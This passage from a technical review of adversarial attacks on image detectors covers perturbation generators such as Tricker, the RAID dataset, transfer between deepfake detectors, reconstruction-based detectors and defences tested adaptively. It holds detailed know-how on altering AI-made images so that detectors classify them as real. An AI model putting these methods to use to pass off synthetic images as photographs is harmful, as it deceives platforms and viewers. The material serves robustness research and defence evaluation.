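The evidence so far comes from per-image attacks. A perturbation generator could give more general evidence because it uses the same weights for thousands of images. If its effective changes were consistently around the eyes, for example, that pattern would be harder to dismiss as a quirk of a few photographs. But where a generator puts its changes also depends on its own architecture. Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks tended to change edges and corners, and the generators that Nakka and Alahi examined covered whole photographs with one texture.

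The published generators don't settle the matter, for reasons that a small calculation makes clear. Bose and Aarabi's face generator minimises a fooling loss plus the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. For a linear score with weights $w$, the smallest perturbation in this norm that lowers the score by $d$ is

$$\delta = -\frac{d}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

Every pixel with a non-zero weight changes, in proportion to its weight. Suppose an image has 10 object pixels with a weight of 5 and 1,000 background pixels with a weight of 1, and the attacker wants to lower the score by 1. Here $\|w\|_2^2 = 1{,}250$, so each object pixel changes by 0.004 and each background pixel by 0.0008. The object contributes $10 \times 5 \times 0.004 = 0.2$ to the drop, and the background contributes $1{,}000 \times 0.0008 = 0.8$.

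A penalty on total size thus keeps the perturbation faint without making it local. A magnified picture of the perturbation can also mislead. Papers often multiply a perturbation by 10 or 30 to make it visible. In this calculation, the object would stand out in such a picture because its pixels change five times as much as the background's, even though 80% of the effect comes from the background.

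Wei and colleagues used the detector's proposals in UEA's attention weight to direct the feature loss towards objects, so finding stronger changes on objects would only confirm that the weight worked. LGP's weight has the same problem.

### A masking test

Two kinds of masking would provide better evidence. Cutting a finished perturbation shows which part of it does the damage. Training or optimising under the mask shows whether a region is enough by itself. A full test on a perturbation generator could run as follows:

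1. Draw masks from human-made boxes: one for the objects, one for a band around them and one for the rest of the background.
2. Save the generator's perturbation for every test image. Apply only the part inside each mask, round to whole colour values and measure the mAP.
3. Train a new generator for each mask with the same L-infinity budget, using $x' = x + M \circ G_\phi(x)$. The mask also blocks the gradients from forbidden pixels, so the generator learns to use the ones it has.
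4. Repeat with masks of equal area in random places, and with random noise inside the original masks.
5. Report the share of pixels in each mask, and count missed objects separately from false boxes, by object size.

Using masks of equal area matters because a background mask may otherwise cover five times as many pixels as an object mask. Counting false boxes separately also matters because they, rather than the effect of distant pixels, caused much of the fall in mAP with the background patches.

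Cutting a perturbation down to one region isn't enough to measure that region's contribution, because the effects of two regions on detection don't have to add up. Suppose a face has a score of 0.9 and the detector's threshold is 0.5. If the object and background parts of a perturbation each lower the score by 0.3, they hide the face together but not separately. If each lowers it by 0.45, either part hides the face alone. The object part would appear useless in the first case and sufficient in the second, though it contributes half the total reduction in score in both.

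A per-image version of the third step already exists for classifiers. In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran PGD against Inception-v3 on nine photographs, with the budget set to zero inside the object's box. The classifier's average confidence in the right class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the right class never appeared among its top ten guesses. The attack changed 49% of the pixels on average, though 15.5% was enough for a picture of a hammer.

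Nine images are too few for a general conclusion, and the boxes sometimes missed a small part of the object. An object detector might also resist this attack better, because it scores each box separately and has learned to tell objects from their surroundings. But an attacker could use the same method on a detector by setting the perturbation budget to zero inside every box and attacking the detector's scores as usual.

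For faces, the usefulness of such a test would depend on the photographs. In Bose and Aarabi's cropped test images, one face fills much of the frame, so a mask around the face would remove little of the perturbation. Masks for the eyes, mouth and cheeks would be more informative for these images. Street scenes with small faces would suit the background test better.

### Noise and patches on synthetic-image detectors

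A synthetic-image detector outputs no boxes, so "on the object" has no clear meaning, but changes to a small region might still be enough to fool it. Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025), in *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025*, compared local patches with noise spread over the whole image for a public competition. Entrants had to alter 1,403 AI-made images so that detectors would classify them as real. For each detector an image fooled, the entry earned that image's SSIM with the original, so visible damage lowered the score.

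Göller and colleagues found that patches could fool the detectors, but only if they covered fairly large areas, which lowered the SSIM. Noise over the whole image was more successful and less visible. They optimised this noise separately for each image rather than training a generator to produce it. The noise fooled the two detectors available to entrants, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, on 98.6% and 98.0% of the images, and the entry came third in the competition.

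The comparison between whole-image noise and patches is described in words, with single examples instead of average scores. The example patch lowered DenseNet-121's probability of "fake" from 100% to 0.5%, with an SSIM of 0.938. The two whole-image noise examples had SSIMs of 0.918 and 0.997, one below and one above the patch's score. An advantage for noise is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown.

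One possible reason is that these detectors combine evidence from the whole picture. Imagine a detector that averages the scores of 100 regions, each of which is 1 for a typical AI-made image, and answers "real" if the average is below zero. To get that answer, noise over the whole image has to lower each region's score by just over 1, while a patch that covers only ten regions has to lower each of their scores by more than 10. An object detector doesn't average a small face with the rest of the photograph, so a local change can have its full effect on the face's score.

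The scoring rule also favoured faint changes. Göller and colleagues note that patches are still a simple option when concealment doesn't matter, as with a sticker on a real object. The result holds only for the detectors they could optimise against. Two other detectors, which the organisers kept hidden, classified only 3.2% and 3.9% of the same images as real.

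## Generators against detectors of AI-made images

An attacker can train a perturbation generator against a synthetic-image detector without a loss over many bounding boxes. Researchers have known since at least *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020) that such detectors are vulnerable, whether or not the attacker has their weights. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) trained perturbation generators called Trickers using gradients from frozen detectors and compared them with two strong per-image attacks. A Tricker makes the detector it was trained against miss almost every AI-made image. Its effect on other detectors ranges from almost complete to none, and JPEG compression explains some of its apparent success.

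### Training for the answer "real"

Tricker outputs a complete new image, as Baluja and Fischer's adversarial autoencoders did. For an AI-made image $x$ and its altered version $\tilde x$, training minimises

$$L = \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\tilde x)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{RMSE}(x,\tilde x)$$

Here $p(\tilde x)$ holds the detector's probabilities for "real" and "fake", and $q = (1, 0)$ is the output the attacker wants. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and with this $q$ it equals $-\log p_{\text{real}}$. This value is 4.6 when the detector gives the image a 1% chance of being real, 0.69 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%, so training concentrates on images that the detector still confidently flags. The similarity loss, RMSE, is the root-mean-square change per colour value and does not limit the change to any single value.

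The idea comes from Adversarial Reality, which Ciftci and colleagues published in 2025. Awad and colleagues could not rebuild the method from its description, so they do not compare it directly with their own. They report that its average success was close to 82% against detectors whose gradients it could use, most of which were convolutional. When they trained Tricker with a large weight on RMSE, its success also levelled off at about 82%. With a small weight, it reached nearly 99% within three passes over the training images, and two simpler network designs did almost as well. Adversarial Reality's lower success may therefore be due to a heavier penalty on visible changes rather than a weaker network.

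### The per-image attacks in the comparison

Both per-image attacks build on integrated gradients, a technique for explaining which pixels a network's output depends on. PGD uses the gradient at the current image. An integrated gradient averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $b$, usually black, to the current image:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x)_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + s(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, ds$$

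In practice, the attack approximates the integral with a few points on the path. Suppose an image has one pixel with a value of 0.8, and the detector's "fake" score is $2x$ up to a maximum of 1. The score is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction. Along the path from 0 to 0.8, the gradient is 2 for the first 0.5 and 0 after that, an average of 1.25. The integrated gradient is $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$, and its positive sign correctly indicates that darkening the pixel will lower the score once the value falls below 0.5.

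MIG steps in the direction of the integrated gradient and adds momentum, which carries earlier steps' directions into the current one. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), MIG works best when it keeps the earlier directions at full weight.

MuMoDIG averages over several baselines instead of using only a black one. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, found that the choice of baselines matters a great deal. If a baseline pixel is brighter than the image pixel, $x_i - b_i$ is negative, so the attack may push the pixel the wrong way. They therefore sort the values in each colour channel, cut the sorted list into random groups and replace every value with the lowest in its group. For example, the groups (10, 40) and (50, 200) become (10, 10) and (50, 50), so no baseline pixel is brighter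 than the image pixel. MuMoDIG also averages over resized and slightly distorted copies of the image.

With a ResNet-18 as the surrogate, MIG succeeded 50.8% of the time on average against ImageNet classifiers and defences, and MuMoDIG succeeded 73.9% of the time. A version with several unrestricted baselines succeeded 13.6% of the time.

### Recall close to zero

Awad and colleagues attacked four detectors. RINE and D³ use features from CLIP's image encoder, GramNet is a convolutional network that analyses texture, and SPAI is a transformer that models the frequency spectrum of real photographs. The AI-made images came from five image models: BigGAN, VQDM, VAR, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5. They used a separate Tricker for each of the 20 pairs of detector and image model, and tested it on 2,000 images that had not contributed to its gradients.

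The per-image attacks had an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The recall figures below are averages over the 20 pairs at a threshold of 0.5. LPIPS measures the visible difference between two images by comparing the features a neural network computes for them, and lower is better.

| Attack | Recall | RMSE (0–255 scale) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.36% | – | – |
| PGD | 2.9% | – | – |
| MIG | 1.56% | 7.23 | 0.188 |
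| Tricker | 0.71% | 5.74 | 0.041 |
| MuMoDIG | 0.35% | 5.74 | 0.154 |

The detectors' recall is so low that it barely distinguishes the attacks. More than half of the 1.56% average recall under MIG comes from one pair, GramNet with VAR images, where recall was 17.6%. Without that pair, the average would be 0.72%, practically the same as under Tricker. PGD reduced recall to 0% for three of the detectors, so all the remaining recall under PGD comes from RINE.

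The budgets were unequal too. MIG and MuMoDIG may change any value by up to 16 steps and have no incentive to change less, whereas Tricker pays for every change but has no maximum. The averages for image quality also hide large differences between detectors. The table gives the RMSE for each:

| Detector | Tricker | MIG | MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 6.80 | 9.91 | 9.82 |
| GramNet | 6.38 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
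| RINE | 3.61 | 10.22 | 9.89 |
| SPAI | 6.16 | 6.91 | 1.71 |

On GramNet, Tricker changed the images about four times as much as MuMoDIG did. This is probably due to amortisation, since MuMoDIG succeeded there with much fainter perturbations. On RINE and D³, Tricker changed the images less than MuMoDIG did, but that doesn't show that it beats per-image optimisation, because an attack that minimises the size of the perturbation, such as Carlini-Wagner, might need smaller changes than either.

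Tricker and the per-image attacks also leave different visible marks. In the worst examples Awad and colleagues found, Tricker left rings, over-bright patches and, on one dog, a dark spot below the nose, while the per-image attacks spread grain over the whole picture. No people judged the images, so it is unknown whether viewers would notice one kind of mark more than the other.

### How many images repay the training

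Let $T$ be the time to train a perturbation generator, $t_G$ its time per image and $t_A$ the per-image attack's time. For $N$ images, the amortised attack takes $T + N t_G$ and the per-image attack takes $N t_A$. The amortised attack is faster once $N t_A > T + N t_G$, so the break-even point is

$$N_{\text{BE}} = \left\lceil \frac{T}{t_A - t_G} \right\rceil$$

Against D³, training took 292 seconds per pass over the training images and an average of 32.8 passes, or 9,578 seconds in total. Tricker then needs 0.013 seconds per image, and MIG needs 15.78. The result is $9{,}578 / (15.78 - 0.013) \approx 607.5$, so Tricker saves time from the 608th image. The other values follow in the same way:

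| Detector | Training time | MIG, per image | Break-even with MIG | MuMoDIG, per image | Break-even with MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 s | 608 | 5.55 s | 1,730 |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 s | 1,296 | 2.16 s | 4,693 |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 s | 1,322 | 2.35 s | 4,998 |
| GramNet | 0.8 hours | 0.37 s | 7,956 | 0.49 s | 5,954 |

Training against GramNet was by far the quickest, yet that generator must process the most images before the time it saves over per-image attacks offsets its training time. GramNet's gradients are quick to compute, which shortens training but speeds up the per-image attacks even more. All eight break-even counts fit the rough estimate from Baluja and Fischer's experiments, where a perturbation generator offset its training time within thousands of images rather than millions.

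The formula includes only one training run. An attacker who trained a separate Tricker for each of the five image models would need 3,038 images to break even with MIG on D³, not 608. The calculation also excludes the time to create the 4,000 training images and to find a good value of $\beta$.

The break-even point also depends on which attack the generator is compared with. MIG and MuMoDIG compute several gradients per step so that their perturbations transfer to other models, which an attacker who has the detector doesn't need. Plain PGD already brought D³'s recall to 0%. If PGD took a tenth of MIG's time, which is only a guess, the break-even point on D³ would rise to about 6,100 images.

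### Changing the image model and the detector separately

Transfer tests usually change the detector but keep the same images. Awad and colleagues varied both, because a Tricker trained on BigGAN images might exploit traces that only BigGAN leaves. They tested four conditions: the same image model and detector as in training, a new image model, a new detector, and both new. Changing the image model tests generalisation only for Tricker, because MIG and MuMoDIG optimise directly on each image they alter.

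Trickers mostly worked on images from image models they were not trained on. The clearest exception was BigGAN images with D³, where Trickers trained on the other four image models left an average recall of 42.58%. Training on VQDM images worked best on average. Against GramNet, Trickers trained on VQDM images even altered other models' images less visibly than Trickers trained on those models' own images.

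Transfer to new detectors was much less reliable, and it was asymmetric. When both the detector and the image model were new, Trickers trained through RINE cut GramNet's recall from 93.54% to 6.20%, but Trickers trained through GramNet left RINE's recall at 96.36%, slightly above the 95.98% it had on unaltered images. The asymmetry was smaller between D³ and RINE. Training through D³ left RINE's recall at 16.76%, while training through RINE left D³'s at 47.81%.

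Trickers trained through RINE transfer better than those trained through GramNet, even though they change images the least of all, with an RMSE of 3.61 compared with 6.38 for GramNet. Larger changes therefore can't explain the difference. A more plausible reason is that fooling RINE requires removing evidence that GramNet also uses, while fooling GramNet needs only a change in texture that doesn't affect RINE. Awad and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

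GramNet may also be biased towards calling altered pictures real. The experiment used only AI-made images, so its recall figures don't show whether a detector has lost the ability to separate real images from AI-made ones or its scores have all moved to one side of the threshold. But GramNet still flagged 97.89% of the images after Trickers trained through SPAI had altered them and Awad and colleagues had doubled their size.

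Averaged over all pairs of different detectors, with the image model unchanged, recall was 67.96% after Tricker, 51.1% after MuMoDIG and 45.8% after MIG, so the generator, Tricker, transferred worst. In Naseer and colleagues' targeted attacks on classifiers, generators had transferred better than per-image attacks. The results may differ because MIG is a stronger attack than the per-image attacks in that comparison, or perhaps because its perturbations are larger on some detectors. MIG also transferred better than MuMoDIG, the opposite of the result on ImageNet classifiers, so rankings of attacks on ordinary classifiers may not hold for detectors of AI-made images.

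### The effect of JPEG by itself

Most websites recompress or resize the pictures they receive, which can remove a perturbation but can also harm the detector. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) treats this weakness as a central problem of the field, and its dataset applies 36 kinds of ordinary processing to images from 42 image models. To measure what an attack adds, one has to compare it with the same processing on unattacked images. Awad and colleagues provide this comparison for four operations. The table gives mean recall, where "same" means that the attack used the target's own gradients and "new" that it used another detector's:

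| Processing | No attack | Tricker, same | MIG, same | Tricker, new | MIG, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.07% | 32.15% | 0.46% | 54.78% | 46.37% |
| Blur | 86.08% | 59.24% | 25.37% | 80.98% | 77.82% |
| Half size | 81.09% | 24.67% | 2.70% | 71.11% | 49.46% |
| Double size | 89.42% | 13.91% | 1.60% | 72.47% | 45.01% |

JPEG compression alone brings recall to 55.07%, and adding the transferred Tricker lowers it by only another 0.29 percentage points, to 54.78%. Awad and colleagues write that compression improves the transferred attack, since recall under the attack falls from 67.96% without compression to 54.78% with it.

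JPEG compression without any attack cut GramNet's recall from 93.54% to 0.48%, which accounts for 23 of the 35 points by which the four-detector average dropped. Awad and colleagues warn against attributing GramNet's failure to the attacks. Even with GramNet excluded as a target, the transferred Tricker adds little to JPEG's effect. The other three detectors average 73.3% after JPEG alone and 72.8% after Tricker and JPEG.

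This tiny difference is the net result of larger ones that cancel out. Trickers trained through D³ lowered RINE's recall on compressed images from 72.87% to 53.80%. Trickers trained through GramNet raised SPAI's recall from 83.75% to 90.47%, so an attacker who chose GramNet as the surrogate would have made the images easier for SPAI to detect. The transferred Tricker did lower recall under the other three operations, most clearly when the image was enlarged, where recall was 17 points lower than without an attack.

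When the attacks had access to the detector, JPEG compression weakened Tricker far more than it weakened MIG. Recall was 32.15% after Tricker and 0.46% after MIG. Compression explains only part of Tricker's rise from 0.71%, because that figure covers only image models that a Tricker had trained on, while the figures after processing average over all five image models, four of them new to each Tricker. Doubling the image size does almost no harm to the detectors, yet recall after Tricker was already 13.91% at that size, probably in good part because of the new image models.

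Larger perturbations usually survive compression better. This fits the results on RINE, where MIG's RMSE is almost three times Tricker's. On SPAI, however, MuMoDIG changed the images less than a third as much as Tricker did, but its changes survived JPEG better, with detector recall at 10.81% compared with 37.89% for Tricker. One possible reason is that MuMoDIG averages its gradients over resized and distorted copies of the image, which may favour changes that also survive other processing. Tricker's training included no compression, so adding a differentiable approximation of it before the frozen detector might help.

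Awad and colleagues left out platform-specific processing and watermarks, although real platforms do more than apply one JPEG setting. They also worked only with 256 × 256 pixel images, which are much smaller than most pictures online.

### Perturbations from seven detectors at once

RAID (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) is a public set of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-made images. The team started with 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 images from four image models. They attacked every image with three per-image methods, each at L-infinity budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, producing 216,000 altered images. Each perturbation minimises the average success of seven detectors, including RINE. Developers can test a new detector on these images without computing gradients.

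Unlike Awad and colleagues, they attacked real photographs too, and measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI-made image a higher "fake" score than a random real one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. If an attack makes the detector give every real photograph a higher "fake" score than every AI-made image, AUROC is 0. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything.

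Before building the final set, Eddoubi and colleagues compared single surrogates with groups of them. The table gives the share of AUROC that five detectors lost at a budget of 16/255:

| Perturbations computed on | RINE | Another CLIP detector | ResNet-50 | Modified ResNet-50 | 9 × 9 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 93.7% | 77.6% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 31.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.2% | 7.3% | 100% | 93.3% | 56.5% |
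| The six detectors other than the target | 94.3% | 86.5% | 73.5% | 87.0% | 54.7% |

Perturbations made with a single surrogate worked well mainly on detectors of the same architecture family. Those from RINE hardly affected the two ResNet-50 detectors, so the success of RINE-trained Trickers against GramNet, another ResNet, looks unusual. MIG perturbations from RINE also fooled GramNet almost completely, so amortisation does not explain this success. The cause more likely lies in GramNet itself or in the use of recall at a fixed threshold.

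The modified ResNet-50 lost more AUROC to perturbations from a closely related surrogate than to those from all six surrogates together. But with all six, the attacker doesn't need to know the target's family, and every target lost at least half its AUROC. Random noise of the same maximum size reduced the detectors' AUROC by only 9.8% to 15.9% on average, depending on the budget.

The final RAID images had a mixed effect on detectors from outside the group. At a budget of 16/255, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.15 for OmniAID and from 0.93 to 0.34 for DDA, but only from 0.78 to 0.60 for AIDE. Four simple classifiers that Eddoubi and colleagues built on other pretrained networks lost 12.6% to 27.7%. The original detectors lost at least as much to noise as the lower end of that range, but Eddoubi and colleagues give no noise figure for these four. At this budget the images had an average SSIM of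 0.63 with the originals, and Eddoubi and colleagues don't call the changes imperceptible.

The RAID paper also notes that failing its test shows a detector is vulnerable, but a detector that passes may still fail against an attack that uses the detector's own gradients. AIDE's moderate loss is therefore not evidence that it is robust.

RAID contains no images from perturbation generators. Awad and colleagues trained each Tricker through a single detector. Training a Tricker through several detectors at once is an obvious next experiment, since Baluja and Fischer's perturbation generators transferred much better to new digit classifiers when trained that way. In the 2025 competition that Göller and colleagues entered, the second-placed team also combined gradients from several detectors. *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* credits this team and the winner with superior transfer, but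 the scores combine transfer with image quality, and the top three (2,740, 2,709 and 2,679) are within about 2% of each other.

### What two detectors need to have in common

Two detectors can share pretraining and training images as well as an architecture. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated these factors by training 60 detectors of manipulated or AI-made faces, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or for face recognition) and five sets of training images. They then computed perturbations on each detector with a budget of 8/255 and tested them on the other 59, for a total of 3,540 ordered pairs.

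They used two per-image attacks. AutoAttack combines several standard methods, and CW-EOT minimises a Carlini-Wagner margin averaged over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. The table shows how many percentage points a shared property added to the success rate when the other properties stayed the same:

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
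| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same family (convolutional or transformer), different backbone | 3.7 | 7.1 |

A shared backbone helped AutoAttack most, while shared pretraining and training images mattered more for CW-EOT, so the best surrogate for one attack may be a poor choice for another. However, these factors don't explain why attacks transfer better in one direction between two detectors than in the other. Whether RINE and GramNet share a backbone, for example, doesn't depend on which one is the surrogate.

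Averaged over all possible surrogates, AutoAttack succeeded only 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT 19.52%. Mamede and colleagues argue that such averages make detectors look safer than they are. They also counted an attack as successful if *any* suitable surrogate produced a version of the image that fooled the target. By this measure, the average success rate was 64.48%, even after they excluded surrogates with the target's backbone or its complete training set.

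This is an upper bound that assumes the attacker can try everything. The rules for excluding surrogates imply 60 or 80 attempts per image, depending on the target. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 60 would succeed 95% of the time. Mamede and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker also needs feedback from the detector to learn which version worked, as with NAT's 40 perturbation generators. Where the detector gives feedback, a set of trained perturbation generators would take about a hundredth of a second per attempt if they ran at Tricker's speed.

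### Detectors that measure reconstruction error

Some detectors judge an image by how well an image model can reproduce it. Stable Diffusion and similar models contain an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The autoencoder usually rebuilds images generated by its own model more accurately than it rebuilds photographs. AEROBLADE, which needs no training of its own, measures the LPIPS distance between an image and its reconstruction and flags the image if the distance is small.

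An attacker only has to make an AI-made image harder to reconstruct. Suppose the reconstruction error is 0.02 for a typical AI-made image and 0.05 for a photograph, and the detector's threshold is 0.03. A perturbation that raises the AI-made image's error by slightly more than 0.01 is enough to make the detector classify it as a photograph.

In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) tested this on AEROBLADE and two related detectors, HFI and RDD. One of their attacks moves the picture's latent code as far as possible from its original value. Another directly increases the LPIPS distance between the altered picture and its reconstruction. Neither uses the detector's output, because detection depends on the autoencoder, which is often public. The attacker therefore usually has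 white-box access without extra effort.

Perturbations of 3/255 or 4/255 generally reduced AUROC to 0.5 or below, though it was somewhat higher for RDD than for the other detectors. The attack also transferred from one autoencoder to another. Light JPEG compression helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression harmed them more than it weakened the perturbations. Demchenko and colleagues used only 300 AI-made and 100 real images. They optimised the perturbation for each image separately, but the same losses could train a perturbation generator, since the autoencoder is differentiable and its weights are fixed.

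Other detectors feed the reconstruction error to a trained classifier. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked two of these, DIRE and LaRE², as well as AEROBLADE, each in versions for four image models. Attacks with full access and a perturbation budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to nearly 0% for all twelve combinations of detector and image model.

They trace this to the small size of the reconstruction error. To measure the disturbance, they divided the change in a detector's features by the size of the original features:

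$$\rho(x) = \frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{adv}}) - \phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

For DIRE, $\rho$ averaged about 0.9, so the attack changed the features by almost as much as the whole signal the classifier relies on.

When the surrogate used a different detection method and possibly different training images, average accuracy was between 49% and 52%. A result near 50% is ambiguous, although Jiang and colleagues present it as strong transfer. Half the test images were real, and they found that the target detectors usually put every picture in a single class. Such a detector is 50% accurate whether it calls everything real or everything fake, but only the first helps someone who wants to pass off an AI-made image as a photograph.

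## Defences and what a fixed perturbation generator can test

Running a trained perturbation generator is a first test of a defence that takes little compute. As with RAID's ready-made images, a successful attack shows that the defence has a weakness, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the defence works. The attacker trained the generator against the undefended detector, so the attack may fail only because its perturbations don't suit the defended one.

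Suppose an undefended detector scores an image by adding four pixel values, and the attacker can change each value by 0.1. A generator trained against it learns to lower all four, which reduces the score by 0.4. The defender then switches to a detector that adds the first two values and subtracts the last two. The old perturbation leaves the new score unchanged, so the defence looks perfect. But a generator retrained on the new detector lowers the first two values and raises the last two, which again reduces the score by 0.4.

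A detector's robust accuracy is its accuracy under the worst perturbation within the budget. Any single attack gives an upper bound on it, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. On detectors of AI-made images, for example, JPEG compression weakened the Tricker attack but hardly affected MIG.

Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN generators on ordinary classifiers and tested them on adversarially trained versions of the same classifiers. The attack succeeded on 5.6% to 18.7% of MNIST images and 13.9% to 29.5% of CIFAR-10 images. It beat FGSM and per-image optimisation in 14 of 15 comparisons, so the test was useful for ranking attacks. But the low success rates don't establish how robust the classifiers were, and Xiao and colleagues describe this setting as a weaker threat model.

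### Training through the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. With a perturbation generator, this means retraining with the defence in the gradient path. If the defence is a cleaning step $g$ in front of the detector $f$, the fooling loss becomes

$$\ell\big(f(g(x + G_\phi(x)))\big)$$

and its gradient passes back through $g$ as well as $f$. If the defender has retrained the detector, the attacker uses the new weights. If the defence raises an alarm, the attacker adds a second loss that keeps the alarm quiet.

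Training the generator through a defence fails if the defence hides the gradient without removing the weakness, a problem known as gradient masking. Suppose a cleaning step rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1, and the detector's score is three times the rounded value. The score is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the generator never learns. Yet lowering the pixel by 0.1 still lowers the score by 0.3. The attacker can get round this by rounding in the forward pass but computing the gradient as if the rounding step left its input unchanged.

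Defences that use randomness or an internal optimisation loop often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust, according to the Ecosyste.ms copy of the documentation for RobustBench, a leaderboard of robust classifiers.

An attack can also fail because of a poor setting. RobustDet, a defence for object detectors, uses a small network to judge whether an image is adversarial and adjusts the detector's filters accordingly. Its reported mAP on PASCAL VOC was 41.5% under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, repeated the attack with the released code and weights, changing only PGD's step size from 8/255 to 2/255. The smaller steps got the attack past the network that was supposed to recognise it, and the mAP fell to 0.7%, below the 1.3% of an undefended SSD.

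A defender with a perturbation generator could therefore test in this order:

1. Run the existing generator on the protected detector. If it succeeds, there is no need to go further.
2. Retrain the generator through the defence with the same budget. Training each Tricker took only about one to three hours, so this is usually affordable.
3. On images where the generator still fails, run a per-image attack with several step sizes and random starting points.
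4. Raise the budget until the attack succeeds almost everywhere. If it never does, the attack is faulty, because an unlimited budget would allow the attacker to blank out the image.

### AdvGAN on the MNIST challenge

The *MNIST challenge* (2017) is a rare long-term test of a perturbation generator. Madry and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on PGD examples and invited researchers to attack it with perturbations of L-infinity norm at most 0.3. They released the architecture, the training code and one robust network, but kept the weights of a second network secret until October 2017.

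AdvGAN produced the best black-box entry, which reduced the secret network's accuracy to 92.76%. The runner-up, PGD computed on three independently trained copies, reduced it to 93.54%. Accuracy fell to 88.93% in the semi-white-box setting, where Xiao and colleagues made the test adaptive by training AdvGAN through the public robust network.

Organisers and other researchers later attacked the secret network with full access to its weights:

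| Attack | Network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, as run by Xiao and colleagues | Public | 93.66% |
| Per-image optimisation | Public | 91.69% |
| AdvGAN | Public | 88.93% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | Secret | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random starts | Secret | 89.62% |
| Guided Local Attack (2021) | Secret | 88.00% |

The two networks have different weights, so small differences in accuracy between them mean little. Still, AdvGAN's large lead over PGD probably came mostly from a weak run of PGD, since running PGD from 50 random starts lowered accuracy on the secret network by almost three points. With 50 starts, PGD takes 5,000 gradient steps per image, while AdvGAN did about as well with one forward pass after training.

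The best attack submitted before the leaderboard closed in 2022 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 88.00%, less than one percentage point below AdvGAN's figure. A generator trained through the defence had therefore come close to matching the next four years of per-image attacks. This is encouraging for amortised testing, but the result is limited to small images of digits and a classifier with only ten outputs.

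### Cleaning the image first

The simplest defences leave the detector unchanged and try to remove the perturbation from its input. In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) put a small autoencoder in front of the object detector YOLOv5. The autoencoder halves the image's width and height, then reconstructs the image. They trained it on 18,135 clean photographs of vehicles from COCO, hoping that it would reproduce ordinary image content and discard everything else.

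They tested it on 999 photographs covered with Perlin noise, a smooth procedural texture that computer artists use for clouds and marble:

| Images | mAP | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| With noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| With noise, then cleaned | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

The noise lowered the detector's mAP by 0.125, and cleaning the images with the autoencoder recovered 0.006, about 5% of the loss. At the stricter overlap threshold, cleaning made detection worse, probably because the rebuilt images had lost the fine detail needed to place boxes accurately. Song and colleagues don't report the detector's score on clean photographs that have passed through the autoencoder, so the harm from blurring is unknown.

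The attack was also easy to defend against, because Perlin noise does not use the detector's gradients. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither gradient-based attacks nor an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. Such an attacker would have little trouble defeating the defence, since the autoencoder is differentiable and they could train a perturbation generator through it. Xiao and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that adaptive attacks had defeated most defences of this kind.

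A cleaning network can also be a generator trained alongside the attacker's generator. *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (Jiang, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) trains one network to perturb images and another to restore them, with a loss that rewards the pair for recovering the starting image. On MNIST, the restoring network raised one classifier's accuracy under iterated FGSM from 0.8% to 94.6%. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 9.0% to 44.8%, well below its 85% on clean images.

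These figures come from restoring FGSM-type examples. Jiang and colleagues do not report accuracy on images that their attacking network perturbed and their restoring network then cleaned, which would have been the natural test of the pair. They also report no attack through the restoring network.

### Training the detector on its own attacks

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. At each step, an attacker perturbs the training images, and the optimiser then updates the detector's weights to do better on them:

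$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{det}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

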